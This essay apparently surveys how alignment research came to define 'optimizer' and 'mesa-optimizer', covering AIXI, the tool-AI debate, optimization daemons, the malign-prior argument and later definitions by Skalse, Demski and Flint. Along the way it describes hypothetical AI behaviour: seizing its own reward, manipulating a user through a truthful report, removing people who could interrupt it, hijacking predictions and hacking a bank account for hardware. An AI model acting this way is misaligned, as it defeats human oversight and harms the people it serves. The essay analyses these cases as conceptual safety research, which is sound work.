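In the same debate Yudkowsky argued that AIXItl, the computable version, fails in situations like a prisoner's dilemma because it cannot reason about itself. *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008) draws possible minds as a region inside a larger space of optimization processes. Natural selection lies outside the region of minds, and arguably AIXI does too. Yudkowsky called AIXI "awfully stupid" for something with infinite power, since it could not even recognize itself in a mirror. Shane Legg, who worked on the theory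 of AIXI, asked in the comments for a mathematical proof, and Yudkowsky pointed to the 2003 discussion. Legg guessed that AIXItl could be "broken", but he was not sure that AIXI could be in any sense that mattered. By this time Yudkowsky was treating AIXI as an unusual member of a category he had already defined, which counts against AIXI being the source of that category.

AIXI became more important later. On Arbital, a website for explaining alignment theory, Yudkowsky (2015) compared it to the perfect rolling sphere of a physics course, an unrealistic object that students have to understand before they can deal with real ones. He described AIXI as an expected-utility maximizer and as a central example throughout the field. He also wrote on the same page that AIXI "searches for the best strategy", so he moved easily from the picture of a utility maximizer to that of a search process.

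Arbital's *AIXI* page classes the agent as an example of "unbounded analysis", the practice of working out how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power before looking for a method that would run on a real machine. Chess is the standard precedent. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because a move does not follow from a position as one step of a calculation follows from the last. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer with unlimited time could play perfectly by searching the tree of all legal continuations. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 47 years later. Shannon's solution was useless as a program, but it cleared up Poe's confusion about what kind of work chess involves. Yudkowsky and his colleagues hoped that AIXI would clear up similar confusions in AI alignment.

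The method has a weakness, because an agent with unlimited computing power never has to decide what to leave out of its search. If a real system's behavior depends heavily on those decisions, the ideal agent will be a misleading model of it.

Other writers at the institute took up both the word "optimizer" and the utility picture. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm 2012) proposed replacing "machine superintelligence" with "machine superoptimizer", because people associate intelligence with unrelated virtues such as honesty and modesty. It defined optimization power as the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments, which is broader than the improbability of a single outcome. Muehlhauser and Helm took this informal definition from Legg but rejected his formal version, which scores an agent by its expected reward, whereas the systems they had in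 mind would have a utility function over states of the world. They also objected that Legg's formalism, like Hutter's, places the agent outside its environment. Their citations and definition both point to utility theory, and they corrected the AIXI tradition as well as borrowing from it.

### Search and the dispute over "tool AI"

Planning programs came out of symbolic AI, the tradition that tried to build intelligence from symbols and logical rules. Yudkowsky had rejected that tradition long before he wrote about optimization. In a 1998 mailing-list message, *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, he called both symbolic AI and its rival, neural networks, "flat wrong". His own design would use classical methods only as a person uses a pocket calculator, for jobs such as arithmetic or chess. Ten years later he still thought the choice between the two was false. He wrote that logic is good for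 checking that a conclusion follows from its premises but is far from the whole of thinking, and that the old symbolic systems would not become intelligent even on a computer the size of the moon.

This makes it unlikely that early talk of "optimization processes" came directly from GPS or STRIPS. But Yudkowsky objected to the logical formulas STRIPS uses to describe the world, not to its search through plans. He kept using search as a model of how a machine finds answers, most clearly in a 2012 exchange with Holden Karnofsky.

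Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had published a long critique of the Singularity Institute. He complained, among other things, that the institute ignored the difference between an *agent* and a *tool*. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it, and the user decides whether to follow it. It does not take actions to maximize a utility parameter. He thought a very intelligent AI could work the same way, and that software naturally develops in that direction.

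Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) reproduces a sketch of such a program, which Karnofsky had written during a discussion with the investor Jaan Tallinn. The program works as follows:

1. It constructs a utility function from the user's request.
2. For each possible action, it predicts the outcome from a fixed set of data.
3. It calculates the utility of that outcome and, if this is the highest so far, stores the action as the leading one.
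4. When it has gone through all the actions, it reports the leading one to the user, along with predictions of what would happen.

Karnofsky contrasted the tool with a utility maximizer, but his program contains a utility function and picks the action that scores highest. It is also a planner in its simplest form, because it generates and evaluates every candidate action. The program would become an agent if its last line carried out the action instead of reporting it. Karnofsky considered this difference essential because reporting the action leaves the decision to a person.

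Yudkowsky objected first to the loop. Google Maps does not check every route, and nobody could write a program that checks every possible action in the world. For a route planner he would start with A* search, which Nilsson and two colleagues published in 1968 while working on Shakey. A* keeps a list of partial routes. It scores each one by adding the distance covered so far to an estimate of the distance remaining, and always extends the route with the lowest score. If the estimates are never too high, the first complete route it selects is the shortest. A faster variant, weighted A*, multiplies the estimates by a constant, which gives more priority to places that seem close to the destination.

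An example, with numbers added for illustration, shows what the change does. A driver can go through town A, which is 4 minutes away and 6 minutes from the destination, or through town B, which is 8 minutes away and 4 minutes from the destination. The program estimates the remaining time as 6 minutes from A and 3 minutes from B.

| Partial route | Time so far | Estimated time left | A* score | Score with estimates doubled |
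|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through A | 4 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Through B | 8 | 3 | 11 | 14 |

A* extends the route through A and finds the best answer, which takes 10 minutes. Weighted A* extends the route through B, finds that it takes 12 minutes, and stops because 12 is below its score of 16 for the route through A. Because it doubles the estimates, weighted A* guarantees only that its answer takes at most twice as long as the best one.

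Both programs have the same objective and the same map, but they give different answers. Yudkowsky concluded that the output of any real planner depends on both its utility function and everything in its algorithm that makes some answers easier to find than others. He gave Rubik's Cube as a harder case. A computer can count the moves in any proposed solution, but that does not give it a practical way to find the shortest one. Mathematicians took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that can solve every position in 20 or fewer. To improve on human plans in general, a machine would have to make such discoveries itself.

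Yudkowsky's second objection was to the report. If Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of positions. If a machine recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, no human could check that the protein would fold as predicted. The designers might then add understandable explanations to the utility function, but an explanation is also an action that affects the person who reads it. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program truthfully reports that death is certain and near. It has predicted that the patient will commit suicide on reading this, which ends the disease at no cost.

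In the same reply, Yudkowsky used AIXI to illustrate the skill he thought such projects needed. A close reader of Hutter's equation can see that the agent would try to seize control of its reward and might drop an anvil on its own head because it cannot represent itself. He credited Hutter with a definition precise enough that Hutter himself came to accept the point about reward. Yudkowsky argued that a tool would need the same kind of specialists because it would share much of an agent's machinery: a model of the world, a way to find plans and a representation of what the user wants.

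Yudkowsky responded to Karnofsky's prediction about where software was heading by listing programs that act without asking anyone, such as those that control a car's fuel mixture or trade shares within microseconds. But he allowed that a planning tool might turn out to be the best design, and admitted that he had made little progress in saying precisely how much safety is gained by requiring a person to approve each plan.

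The exchange is the best evidence in these early texts for the planner picture. Yudkowsky used expected utility and AIXI to describe what a machine would aim for, and search to explain which answer it would produce.

### Natural selection as a third source

Natural selection is a more likely source of the term itself than either picture, since Yudkowsky named it as one of the three cases he generalized from. In a reply under *Optimization* that is evidently his, he said he wrote "optimization processes" instead of "optimizers" partly to cover natural selection and partly because many results have no single author. A nuclear power plant, for example, is the product of an economy and a history of science.

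Evolution fits neither picture well. It resembles a search in that it generates variants and keeps the ones that reproduce, but it has no model for looking ahead and no stored description of what it is searching for. *Thou Art Godshatter* says only that natural selection "sort-of reasons consequentially". Evolution is not an expected-utility maximizer either. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky wrote that neither evolution nor human beings have consistent utility functions, so calling them optimization processes is an approximation that describes the sort of work they do.

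Evolution also gave him an example of one optimization process producing another. The essay calls humans "optimized optimizers". Natural selection shaped the brain over millions of years, and people can now design in an afternoon a machine more intricate than anything natural selection could produce in that time. Neither the Outcome Pump nor Karnofsky's loop has this two-level structure. Alignment researchers later applied the idea to machine learning, at first under the name "optimization daemons". The two processes can favor different outcomes. Natural selection favors whatever leaves more descendants, for example, but humans use birth control.

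## Which picture lay behind the definition of a mesa-optimizer?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that runs its own search for outputs that score well on an objective stored inside it. The paper cites no classical planning program, although the definition sounds like a description of one, STRIPS. Earlier work on the problem had grown out of a comparison between AI and evolution and out of the theory of prediction behind AIXI.

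### Humans as a product of evolution

On December 31, 2003, Wei Dai asked the SL4 mailing list why people are not faithful servants of their genes. *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*, which reprints the message, describes two ways genes get us to serve them: built-in desires, and beliefs learned in childhood that justify having children. Birth control defeats the purpose of the desires, and since the printing press, new ideas have spread too fast for the old beliefs to keep up. Dai expected a superintelligence to get around its designers' constraints just as easily. He suggested it might help to build only one, or to stop several from discussing philosophy with each other.

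Dai's message mentions neither search nor utility functions, and it probably had little influence. He says that it went mostly unnoticed, that he largely forgot it himself, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) probably reinvented the idea around 2016.

Arbital's *Optimization daemons* probably dates from the same time, according to the LessWrong Wiki page of the same name. There, Yudkowsky explained that a system under enough optimization pressure can become an optimizer itself. His example was again the human brain, a product of natural selection. At first, people's goals correlated with reproduction, but the correlation weakened after people began to share ideas and their abilities grew quickly. Yudkowsky called the new optimizer a "daemon" of the process that produced it, so humans are daemons of natural selection. He worried that a powerful AI could accidentally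 create a daemon while improving some part of itself. In his example, the daemon takes over the AI and pursues something that used to correlate with the amount of available memory.

He thought an AI would be safe from daemons if the optimization pressure was too weak to create one, or if the system being optimized was too simple to contain one. A three-layer network with no feedback loops and fewer than a trillion neurons would probably be simple enough. Otherwise the AI would have to understand the problem well enough to avoid it, or create only subagents that shared all its goals and safety properties.

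Yudkowsky was using "optimization" in the broad sense of his 2008 essays. The page describes a daemon as a system capable of "consequentialist optimization", meaning that it chooses actions for their results. The page does not specify how the system chooses them, so either picture would fit.

### Goal-seeking programs inside a predictor

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes AIXI as an extension of Solomonoff's theory of prediction to an agent that acts, which is why AIXI gives short programs more weight. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that some of these short programs contain intelligent beings who could take control of the predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu's account of the argument, uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules.

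1. A short program specifies simple physical laws and runs them for an immense time. In some of these simulated universes, intelligent life evolves.
2. The program also contains a rule that turns events in its universe into output. It might report the state of one cell at regular intervals.
3. The inhabitants notice that their physics is simple in just the way a computer scientist would choose, and infer that somebody may be using their universe to make predictions.
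4. They arrange for the output to match the data, so that the program keeps its weight. When an important decision depends on a prediction, they change the output to suit their own aims.

Few of the inhabitants have to care about this. In a later retelling, Christiano calculated that if they make the attempt with a probability of only 1 percent, the penalty is about 7 bits, as if the program were 7 bits longer.

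Christiano was replying to *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, which objects that the inhabitants could not know how to affect the output, because the output rule is independent of their physical laws. If the rule consists of 80 instructions, each of which writes a 0, writes a 1 or does nothing, there are 3^80 possible rules, and nothing they observe would favor one over another. He answered that they could act on many possible rules at once and ignore the ones they cannot affect. An honest program's output rule also adds to its length, because it has to pick out one particular camera or data set from a whole simulated universe. He thought most rules would be more likely to pick up something a civilization had built to attract attention.

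*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises another difficulty. The predictor is uncomputable, so no program can contain beings who run it or who exactly simulate anyone else running it. The argument must therefore be about approximations. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes how conversations at a conference partly won over a critic. The critic had reasoned that if an ideal predictor gives significant weight to the simulation hypothesis, its users should too, so the inhabitants' influence is not really an attack.

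Whether or not the argument holds for Solomonoff's predictor, it contributed a general point to the idea of a mesa-optimizer. A process that searches through programs and scores them only on their output may select one that pursues a goal, because pursuing a goal is one way to produce good output. In the argument, the dangerous agent is one of the predictor's hypotheses about the world, whereas most worries about AIXI concern AIXI's own pursuit of reward.

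Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, restated the problem with two utility maximizers in *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* (February 2017). Agent A wants a rocket that can reach Neptune. It can think about rockets itself, or simulate an alien civilization, B, and ask for a design. B's rocket might work but also carry robots that serve B's aims. In the formal version, a design is a string of bits that works only if a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, turns it into a string starting with 100 zeros. A would need about 10^30 guesses to find a working design. B already knows of some and offers a treacherous one, which A accepts because it cares more about getting a working rocket than about avoiding treachery. Taylor concluded that A is vulnerable only because B knows something that A does not. If A could see everything B knows, it would ignore B's advice and choose a design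 itself.

Twelve days later Taylor came closer to the planner picture. *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti daemon immune system* models an agent as a tree, with a main goal at the top and levels of subagents with subgoals below it, which Taylor called "similar to hierarchical planning". GPS also broke goals into subgoals, but its subgoals were only entries in memory. Taylor's subagents can develop their own aims at any level, so she expected an efficient agent to spend some of its resources on keeping them working toward its main goal.

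In 2018 Christiano asked whether the *smallest* Boolean circuit (a network of logic gates) that solves a problem could be a daemon. He suspected that it could not. A daemon has to work out that solving the problem serves its own goals, and a circuit could save gates by skipping this reasoning and solving the problem directly. One reader objected that the smallest circuit might work by pursuing useful subgoals, much as people pursue tasty food and friendship without calculating their effect on reproduction. It would then keep pursuing them where they no longer helped. Christiano agreed that this was important.

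### A definition based on internal structure

Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace the word "daemon" because they thought it made people imagine something humanlike. They chose "mesa", from a Greek word for "below", as the opposite of "meta". A meta-optimizer produces or improves a training process, while a mesa-optimizer is a product of one. They added that a mesa-optimizer is the trained network itself, not a small agent inside it.

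They call a system an optimizer if it meets these conditions:

- It has a search space, which may consist of outputs, policies, plans, strategies or something similar.
- It searches this space internally for elements that score high.
- The objective function that supplies the scores is "explicitly represented within the system".

This definition is broader than the planner picture. Gradient descent counts as an optimizer because it searches through possible weights for ones with a low error, although it makes no plans. STRIPS, a crude planner, also counts if we treat its goal test as a score of 1 or 0. AIXI, the central example of the utility picture, doesn't clearly qualify, because the definition concerns the algorithm that a system physically runs, and AIXI is an equation that no machine can compute.

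Behavior alone does not qualify a system either. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but does not search for ways to do it. The optimizer was the person who designed the cap. The example comes from Daniel Filan, who used it in 2018 against the idea that something optimizes a quantity if the quantity would be much lower without it. Filan realized that Yudkowsky could easily rule out a bottle cap, since "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description than "an optimizer". So he added a more complicated example, his liver. He could not earn money without it, but it would be strange to say that his liver is optimizing his bank balance.

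Hubinger and colleagues distinguish three objectives, one of which an observer infers from behavior. The *base objective* is the score used in training, and the *mesa-objective* is the one the model's own search uses. The *behavioral objective* is what the model appears to optimize, or more formally, what a perfect method for inferring goals from behavior would recover. The mesa-objective belongs to the planner picture because it is part of a mechanism, while the behavioral objective belongs to the utility picture because it is a function fitted to choices. Hubinger and colleagues recognized that such a fit can be uninformative, a complaint Newell had made about complete sets of preferences. For example, a bottle cap also has a behavioral objective, which might be "1 if it does what it in fact does, and 0 otherwise".

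In a 2021 interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger said he preferred a definition based on mechanism because he wanted to know how likely training is to produce an optimizer. That depends partly on *inductive biases*, the tendencies of a training process to favor some solutions over others that perform equally well. To judge whether these biases favor optimizers, for example because optimizers are simple, one has to know what an optimizer looks like inside.

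His example was a network that learns to solve small mazes, each with a green arrow at the exit. Researchers then test it on larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. It may get lost, go to the exit or go to the arrow. A network that seeks exits and one that seeks arrows behave identically in training, so the researchers can't tell from the training data which one they have.

Filan pointed out that gradient descent mostly selects for behavior and that people understand very little about the insides of networks, so it might be easier to predict that training will produce something that behaves as if it optimizes. Hubinger agreed that training mostly selects for behavior, but said that this doesn't determine how the network will behave in new situations, which is what matters for safety.

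His argument is a good reason to look inside a network, but a weaker reason to look for search in particular. A network that had only learned to move toward anything green would also go to the arrow, without having to compare routes. The paper concedes that "there is no general and precise definition" of an optimizer, which makes it hard to tell whether a given network is one.

### Where the planning examples came from

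The paper's main example of what a mesa-optimizer could look like is TreeQN, a game-playing network published in 2018. TreeQN learns an internal model of its environment and estimates the value of each action by searching a tree of possible futures in that model. Another example is Universal Planning Networks, from the same year, in which the network improves a plan by gradient descent while it runs. The paper also discusses the best programs for chess, shogi and Go, which use Monte Carlo tree search to explore the most promising moves and replies, guided by a neural network's evaluations of positions.

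People programmed the search into all of these systems. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a network could learn something similar by itself, because researchers had already trained *recurrent* networks, which feed their results back into later steps, to run optimization algorithms. They thought two such experiments from 2016 came closest to producing a mesa-optimizer. In each, a network trained by reinforcement learning seemed to have learned its own reinforcement learning procedure, which let it adapt to new tasks without further changes to its weights.

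None of the 35 works in the bibliography describes a symbolic planner such as GPS or STRIPS, so the claim that the definition descends from symbolic AI is an interpretation. The definition does resemble symbolic planning, since both involve a stored goal and a loop that looks for ways to meet it, and the authors probably knew of classical planning as most computer scientists do. But the sources they named are planners with learned parts and programs that search game trees. Game-tree search has its own history, which goes back at least to Shannon's 1950 work on chess.

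The bibliography doesn't list Hutter either, or the founders of expected utility theory. The theory of universal prediction does appear, through a 2016 argument by Christiano that Hubinger and colleagues cite when they say that a search for the shortest program that solves a task might well find an optimizer. If a network has to find the way through one enormous maze, for example, a list of every turn would be very long, but a general method for solving mazes is short. A training process that favors short descriptions could therefore produce a general maze-solver from a single maze.

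Hubinger and colleagues cite Christiano's 2018 question about the smallest circuits for the opposite case. A short program can describe a long search because it can loop, but a circuit has no loops, so every step of the search needs its own gates. They conjectured that the smallest circuit for a problem is never a mesa-optimizer. More generally, they expected penalties on a solution's length to favor search and penalties on its running time to disfavor it. Real networks face limits of both kinds. They also cite Arbital's page on daemons and use evolution as an analogy throughout, though they warn that the comparison would not survive close scrutiny.

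### An argument in bits

Hubinger and colleagues also made a more general argument for why training might produce search. They took Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power, in which each bit halves a set of possibilities, and applied it to policies. Guaranteeing a certain level of performance requires a minimum number of halvings. Training can do these in advance, or the trained model can do them when it meets a particular situation.

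Suppose a model will face N situations, each of which requires a completely different policy. Training has P bits of optimization power to spend. It can use f(x) of them to build a model that supplies x bits of its own whenever it runs. It divides the remainder equally among the N situations, to tune the model's responses to each. The total for each situation is

(P − f(x)) / N + x

and the model assumes that training selects the x that makes this largest. The paper leaves f unspecified. For illustration, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be 10x². The best value of x is then N/20, as long as training can afford it.

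| Situations (N) | Best x | Bits spent on building search | Tuning per situation | Total per situation | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10 | 499.5 | 500.5 | 500 |
| 200 | 10 | 1,000 | 45 | 55 | 50 |
| 600 | 30 | 9,000 | 1.7 | 31.7 | 16.7 |

Search adds almost nothing when there are 20 situations but supplies nearly all the optimization when there are 600, because training has to divide its tuning among all the situations, while the model can apply its whole search to whichever one comes up. Hubinger and colleagues compared plants, whose simple responses evolution has to tune in advance, with animals, which can work out what to do from what they see.

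They called this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. One is that situations have nothing in common. If they do overlap, tuning for one also helps with others, and search has less of an advantage. The result also depends on how many bits each amount of search requires. In the table, a tiny amount of search takes almost no bits, so some search is always worthwhile. But suppose that search is useless until training has used 4,000 bits on it, so that any positive x requires 4,000 + 10x² bits. The best x is then zero until N reaches 400, where it jumps to 20. Gradient descent takes small steps and might never cross such a gap. Hubinger and colleagues discuss this problem as *reachability* and note that a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance at all.

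Even if these assumptions hold, the argument moves from a measure of results to a conclusion about mechanism. As with Yudkowsky's switch panel, the number of bits is the same whatever method produced the result. A model that supplies x bits while it runs must do some useful computation about the situation in front of it, but it need not generate candidates and score them. To support the conclusion that the model searches, the paper says that search is the best method known for games such as chess and Go. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a plain network would plausibly have to learn something like tree search to play chess well, which researchers can test by examining trained networks.

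### Search and coherence

When the paper turns to the ways a mesa-objective could differ from the base objective, it summarizes their relationship in two lines:

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

In the first line, training chooses the weights θ whose policy π_θ has the highest expected score on the base objective. In the second, the mesa-optimizer follows the policy with the highest expected score on its mesa-objective. The second line has the same form as the expected-utility formula, with policies in place of actions, and has no term for search. It depends on the authors' stated assumption that the mesa-optimizer finds the best possible policy for its objective. They cite as their source a forthcoming work by van Merwijk on AI development as a *principal-agent problem*, the economists' term for cases where one party hires another whose interests may differ.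 The utility picture in the paper thus comes from economics, with no reference to AIXI.

The clearest link between the two pictures is in a footnote. Hubinger and colleagues write that what ultimately worries them is optimization toward "some coherent but unsafe objective". They assume, and think it reasonable, that a system that searches has enough structure for us to expect a coherent objective. But they admit that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for coherence, and call for further work. Abram Demski later criticized the definition, as did Joar Skalse, one of Hubinger's co-authors.

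A coherent objective is one that a system pursues consistently across situations, which is close to what expected utility theory requires of preferences. The paper defines a mesa-optimizer by its mechanism, as the planner picture does, but much of its case for worrying about one therefore comes from the utility picture.

That makes "hybrid" a fair description of the paper, though the word does not appear in it. Taken alone, the definition is purely a planner's, and the formulas are just convenient notation. But a bare search over an explicit objective is not yet the danger that the paper describes. A chess program could search thoroughly but pick its moves by a different scoring rule in every position, so that it tries to win a pawn on one move and to lose it on the next. It would have an internal search and an explicit objective at every move, but it would not consistently steer the game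 toward any result.

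## Can a system maximize without searching, or search without maximizing?

A system can do either without the other. A chess program that changes its scoring rule at every move searches, but it doesn't steer the game toward any particular outcome. A thermostat steers the temperature of a room without searching. Alignment researchers proposed several ways to distinguish searching from steering after the mesa-optimizer paper appeared.

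### Two senses of "optimizer"

In *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019), Joar Skalse distinguished between a system that runs an optimization algorithm and one that reliably pushes its environment in some direction, as people do.

His example of the first without the second is a program that solves linear programs. A linear program is a problem of finding the largest value of a sum, subject to limits. Suppose a workshop earns 3 for each chair and 2 for each stool, and can make at most four items a day, including at most two chairs. The solver searches the possible production plans and returns two chairs and two stools, which earn 10. But if someone connected its output to a robot's motors, we would have no reason to expect the robot to move toward any particular goal.

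A simple agent can maximize reward with almost no search. Suppose a robot in a corridor of five squares gets a reward at the right-hand end. It learns from that reward and keeps a table with a row for each square and a column for each of its two actions, "left" and "right". Each entry estimates how much reward will follow. After enough practice, the entry for "right" is the higher one in every row, so the robot goes to the end from wherever it starts. It never compares routes. It does compare two entries before each move, which is a very minimal kind of search, but a programmer could copy the higher-rated action from each row into a second table, and the robot would behave the same way without comparing entries.

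Skalse thought that some arguments about AI risk switch from one meaning of "optimizer" to the other. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom imagines a program that only answers questions but manages its own search in a sophisticated way. It might form a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and removing the people who could interrupt it. Skalse saw no argument that powerful search would lead to action in the world. A very fast solver of linear programs differs from one that also tries to stop people from turning it off, and the first might be the better solver.

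Evan Hubinger replied that a searching program would not generally turn itself into an agent, but that training could make this change from outside, producing a searching program early on and an agent later. Rohin Shah suggested that the two differ in their knowledge of the environment. If someone encoded how the world works in a formula and asked a powerful solver for actions that would achieve a goal, the solver would look like an agent. STRIPS is a small example of such a setup, since its operators describe what the robot's actions do.

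As another reader insisted, every search affects the world because it runs on a physical machine, but that doesn't mean it steers the world. A more worrying case from the same discussion is a program that chooses among other programs by how soon they will produce an answer. It might choose one that sends radio signals to a nearby router, breaks into a bank account and orders faster hardware. Scoring programs by a fixed estimate of their running time, instead of the actual time, would remove this incentive. The danger here comes from a score that depends on events outside the computation, and a stronger search would increase that danger.

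### Selection and control

Abram Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* (2019) in response to the mesa-optimizer paper. His example of selection is simulated annealing, an algorithm that improves a candidate solution through random changes and accepts fewer and fewer changes for the worse as it runs. It can score any candidate, and trying a bad one does no harm because only the final answer matters.

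A heat-seeking missile is his example of control. It flies a single path and cannot go back to try another. Its sensors give it partial feedback on the way, but the full result arrives too late to use. Each turn also affects which turns are possible later.

Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power is easier to apply to annealing than to the missile. In annealing, the set of candidates and the scoring function are given, so an observer can work out how few candidates score as well as the answer. For the missile, the observer has to imagine the paths it did not take, and may have to guess its goal.

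Demski objected that the definition of a mesa-optimizer covers only selection. It excludes bottle caps, as intended, but it also excludes powerful controllers. A plant, for example, achieves complicated results in a complicated environment with no apparent stored target. A missile could track its target in a simple world model and calculate its course from a formula. Demski was not sure whether real missiles work this way, but such a missile would not be a mesa-optimizer, even with a world model and an objective, because it would not compare alternatives. He thought a trained network of this type might be severely misaligned, though it would not explicitly plan to betray anyone.

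One of the paper's authors endorsed the distinction and explained why they had concentrated on selection. He argued that, given a very different input, a system that searches will still pick an output that scores well on its objective, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working altogether, but he had little confidence in this argument. He added that a purely behavioral definition would be useful, because the harm comes from a system's behavior, but that he and his co-authors had been unable to find one. Demski agreed that the argument was weak. He pointed out that a missile-like network would spend little computation on its decisions, so a training method that prevented search by limiting computation might not prevent this kind of network.

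A chess program belongs to both categories. It is a controller because it has to commit to each move, but it chooses the move by selection among many candidates. One can judge its search by how highly the chosen move scores in its own evaluation, and its play by whether it wins. A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a robot with a wrong map can find an excellent route on the map and drive into a wall.

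A reader with experience in engineering argued that search is a last resort. If a hot tub is at 60 degrees Fahrenheit and should be at 102, no sequence of switching the heater on and off will beat leaving it on until the water is warm enough. Demski replied that search is also useful when everything is known, as in chess. Both are right about their own examples, because comparing the water temperature with the target is enough to find the best action for the hot tub, while nobody has a comparable rule for chess.

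Demski also remarked that decision theory treats a control problem as if it were a selection problem. The table for the boat example lists two futures so that the better one can be chosen, although the person can live through only one of them. AIXI's equation is the same kind of comparison on the largest possible scale. Readers can easily confuse the utility picture with the planner picture, because they may assume that an agent described by a comparison of options must compare those options itself.

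### Steering without search or utility

A third definition requires neither a search nor a utility function. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations, its *basin of attraction*, to a much smaller set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it. A ball in a valley qualifies because it rolls to the bottom from any side, even after a push. Billiard balls in motion don't qualify, because moving one changes where they come to rest, and neither does a satellite, because it stays in its new orbit after a push.

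One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². If each step moves the estimate x downhill by 0.05 times the slope, a start at 1 gives the estimates 1.2, 1.33, 1.39 and 1.41. If someone overwrites the estimate with 2 while the program is running, the next values are 1.2 and 1.33 again, and the program reaches the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result after such interference. This program also goes wrong if the new value is outside the basin. From −1, for example, it settles on minus the square root of two.

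Flint considers the whole system rather than asking which part is the optimizer. A tree regrows after losing a branch, but it can't be divided into a part that does the growing and a part that is grown. Daniel Filan asks whether his liver is optimizing his bank balance, which Flint compares to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. The bottle cap is not an optimizing system, because water that has escaped has no tendency to return to the bottle.

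Flint measures optimizing systems in several ways. One is robustness, or how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb. If a barrier blocks the ball, gravity will not get it to the bottom of the valley, but a robot with that goal can lift the ball over. Another is retargetability, or whether a tiny physical change would send the system to a different target just as reliably. Changing a few bits in the robot's memory might make it carry the ball to the top of the valley. No such change would redirect a ball rolling on its own, and giving a tree differently shaped leaves would require altering the genes in all its cells. Retargetability is a sign of an explicit objective, since it suggests that the target is stored in one place, but it is not a sign of search. A thermostat does not search, yet turning a dial retargets it.

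The definition is very broad. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page by the research group Dovetail, points out that nearly any definition of this type includes simple systems that settle into a stable state, whereas people usually care about optimization that is surprising or impressive. Flint answers that optimization is a matter of degree. A computer running gradient descent also qualifies, because its own memory reaches the target, so one has to specify which part of the world a system steers. The table below counts only things outside the system.

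| | Steers something outside itself | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | Chess program in a game; STRIPS with an accurate map | Linear-program solver; annealing on a stored problem |
| Does not search | Trained table agent; thermostat; plant; missile that follows a formula | Bottle cap; satellite; network that recognizes faces |

The mesa-optimizer definition covers the top row, and the utility picture is most useful for the left-hand column. Some cases are hard to place. A ball in a valley is both the thing that moves and most of the system that moves it. A program can also solve an optimization problem without generating and scoring any candidates, for example by finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function by setting the slope to zero and solving the equation.

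### Why every system has a behavioral objective

Hubinger and colleagues define the behavioral objective by perfect *inverse reinforcement learning*, a method that works backward from behavior to the reward function it would maximize. The trivial objective that they gave a bottle cap has a counterpart for any system whatever. Let π be the rule that the system follows, and define the utility of a history h as

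U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π would take, and 0 otherwise.

The expected utility of following π is then 1, and no other rule can do better. The construction works even for a brick or a robot that crashes into walls. Saying that a system maximizes some utility function therefore rules out no behavior unless one also restricts what the function may be.

"The box should be at *c*" is a more useful behavioral objective than the trivial function because it excludes most of what a robot could do and predicts its behavior in rooms where nobody has observed it. The trivial function predicts nothing until the behavior is known. It also fails Yudkowsky's test for calling something an optimizer, because writing it down takes as long as listing everything the system does.

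Finding an informative objective is harder than rejecting a trivial one. One proposal counts a system as directed toward a goal to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimizing for this" predicts its behavior. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) tests this proposal on variations of a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. If there is no cheese, every path is equally good, so random wandering is optimal. The same holds if a stone, which cannot move, replaces the mouse, or if a black hole replaces the cheese, because every path ends there. The proposal rules out goals that a system cannot affect. This excludes the stone, but whether it excludes the black hole depends on how one sets up the model. Even with an ordinary mouse, it is unclear whether the goal is this cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger.

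Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their examples support only the weaker conclusion that behavior in one setting does not determine a goal. If a mouse seeks out cheese, an experimenter can try another kind of cheese or feed the mouse first. Each test rules out some candidate goals, although finer distinctions will always remain to be tested.

Failure is also ambiguous. An agent that misses a target may not be pursuing it, or may be pursuing it sensibly on false beliefs. For this reason, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decoded a language model's internal map of a grid and judged the model's moves against both that map and the real grid.

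### Does agent-like behavior imply agent-like structure?

The difference between the two pictures would matter less if a system's behavior constrained its mechanism tightly enough. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture. Dovetail's page *Agent structure problem* calls the idea a "pre-formal conjecture", meaning that nobody has yet stated it precisely enough to prove or refute.

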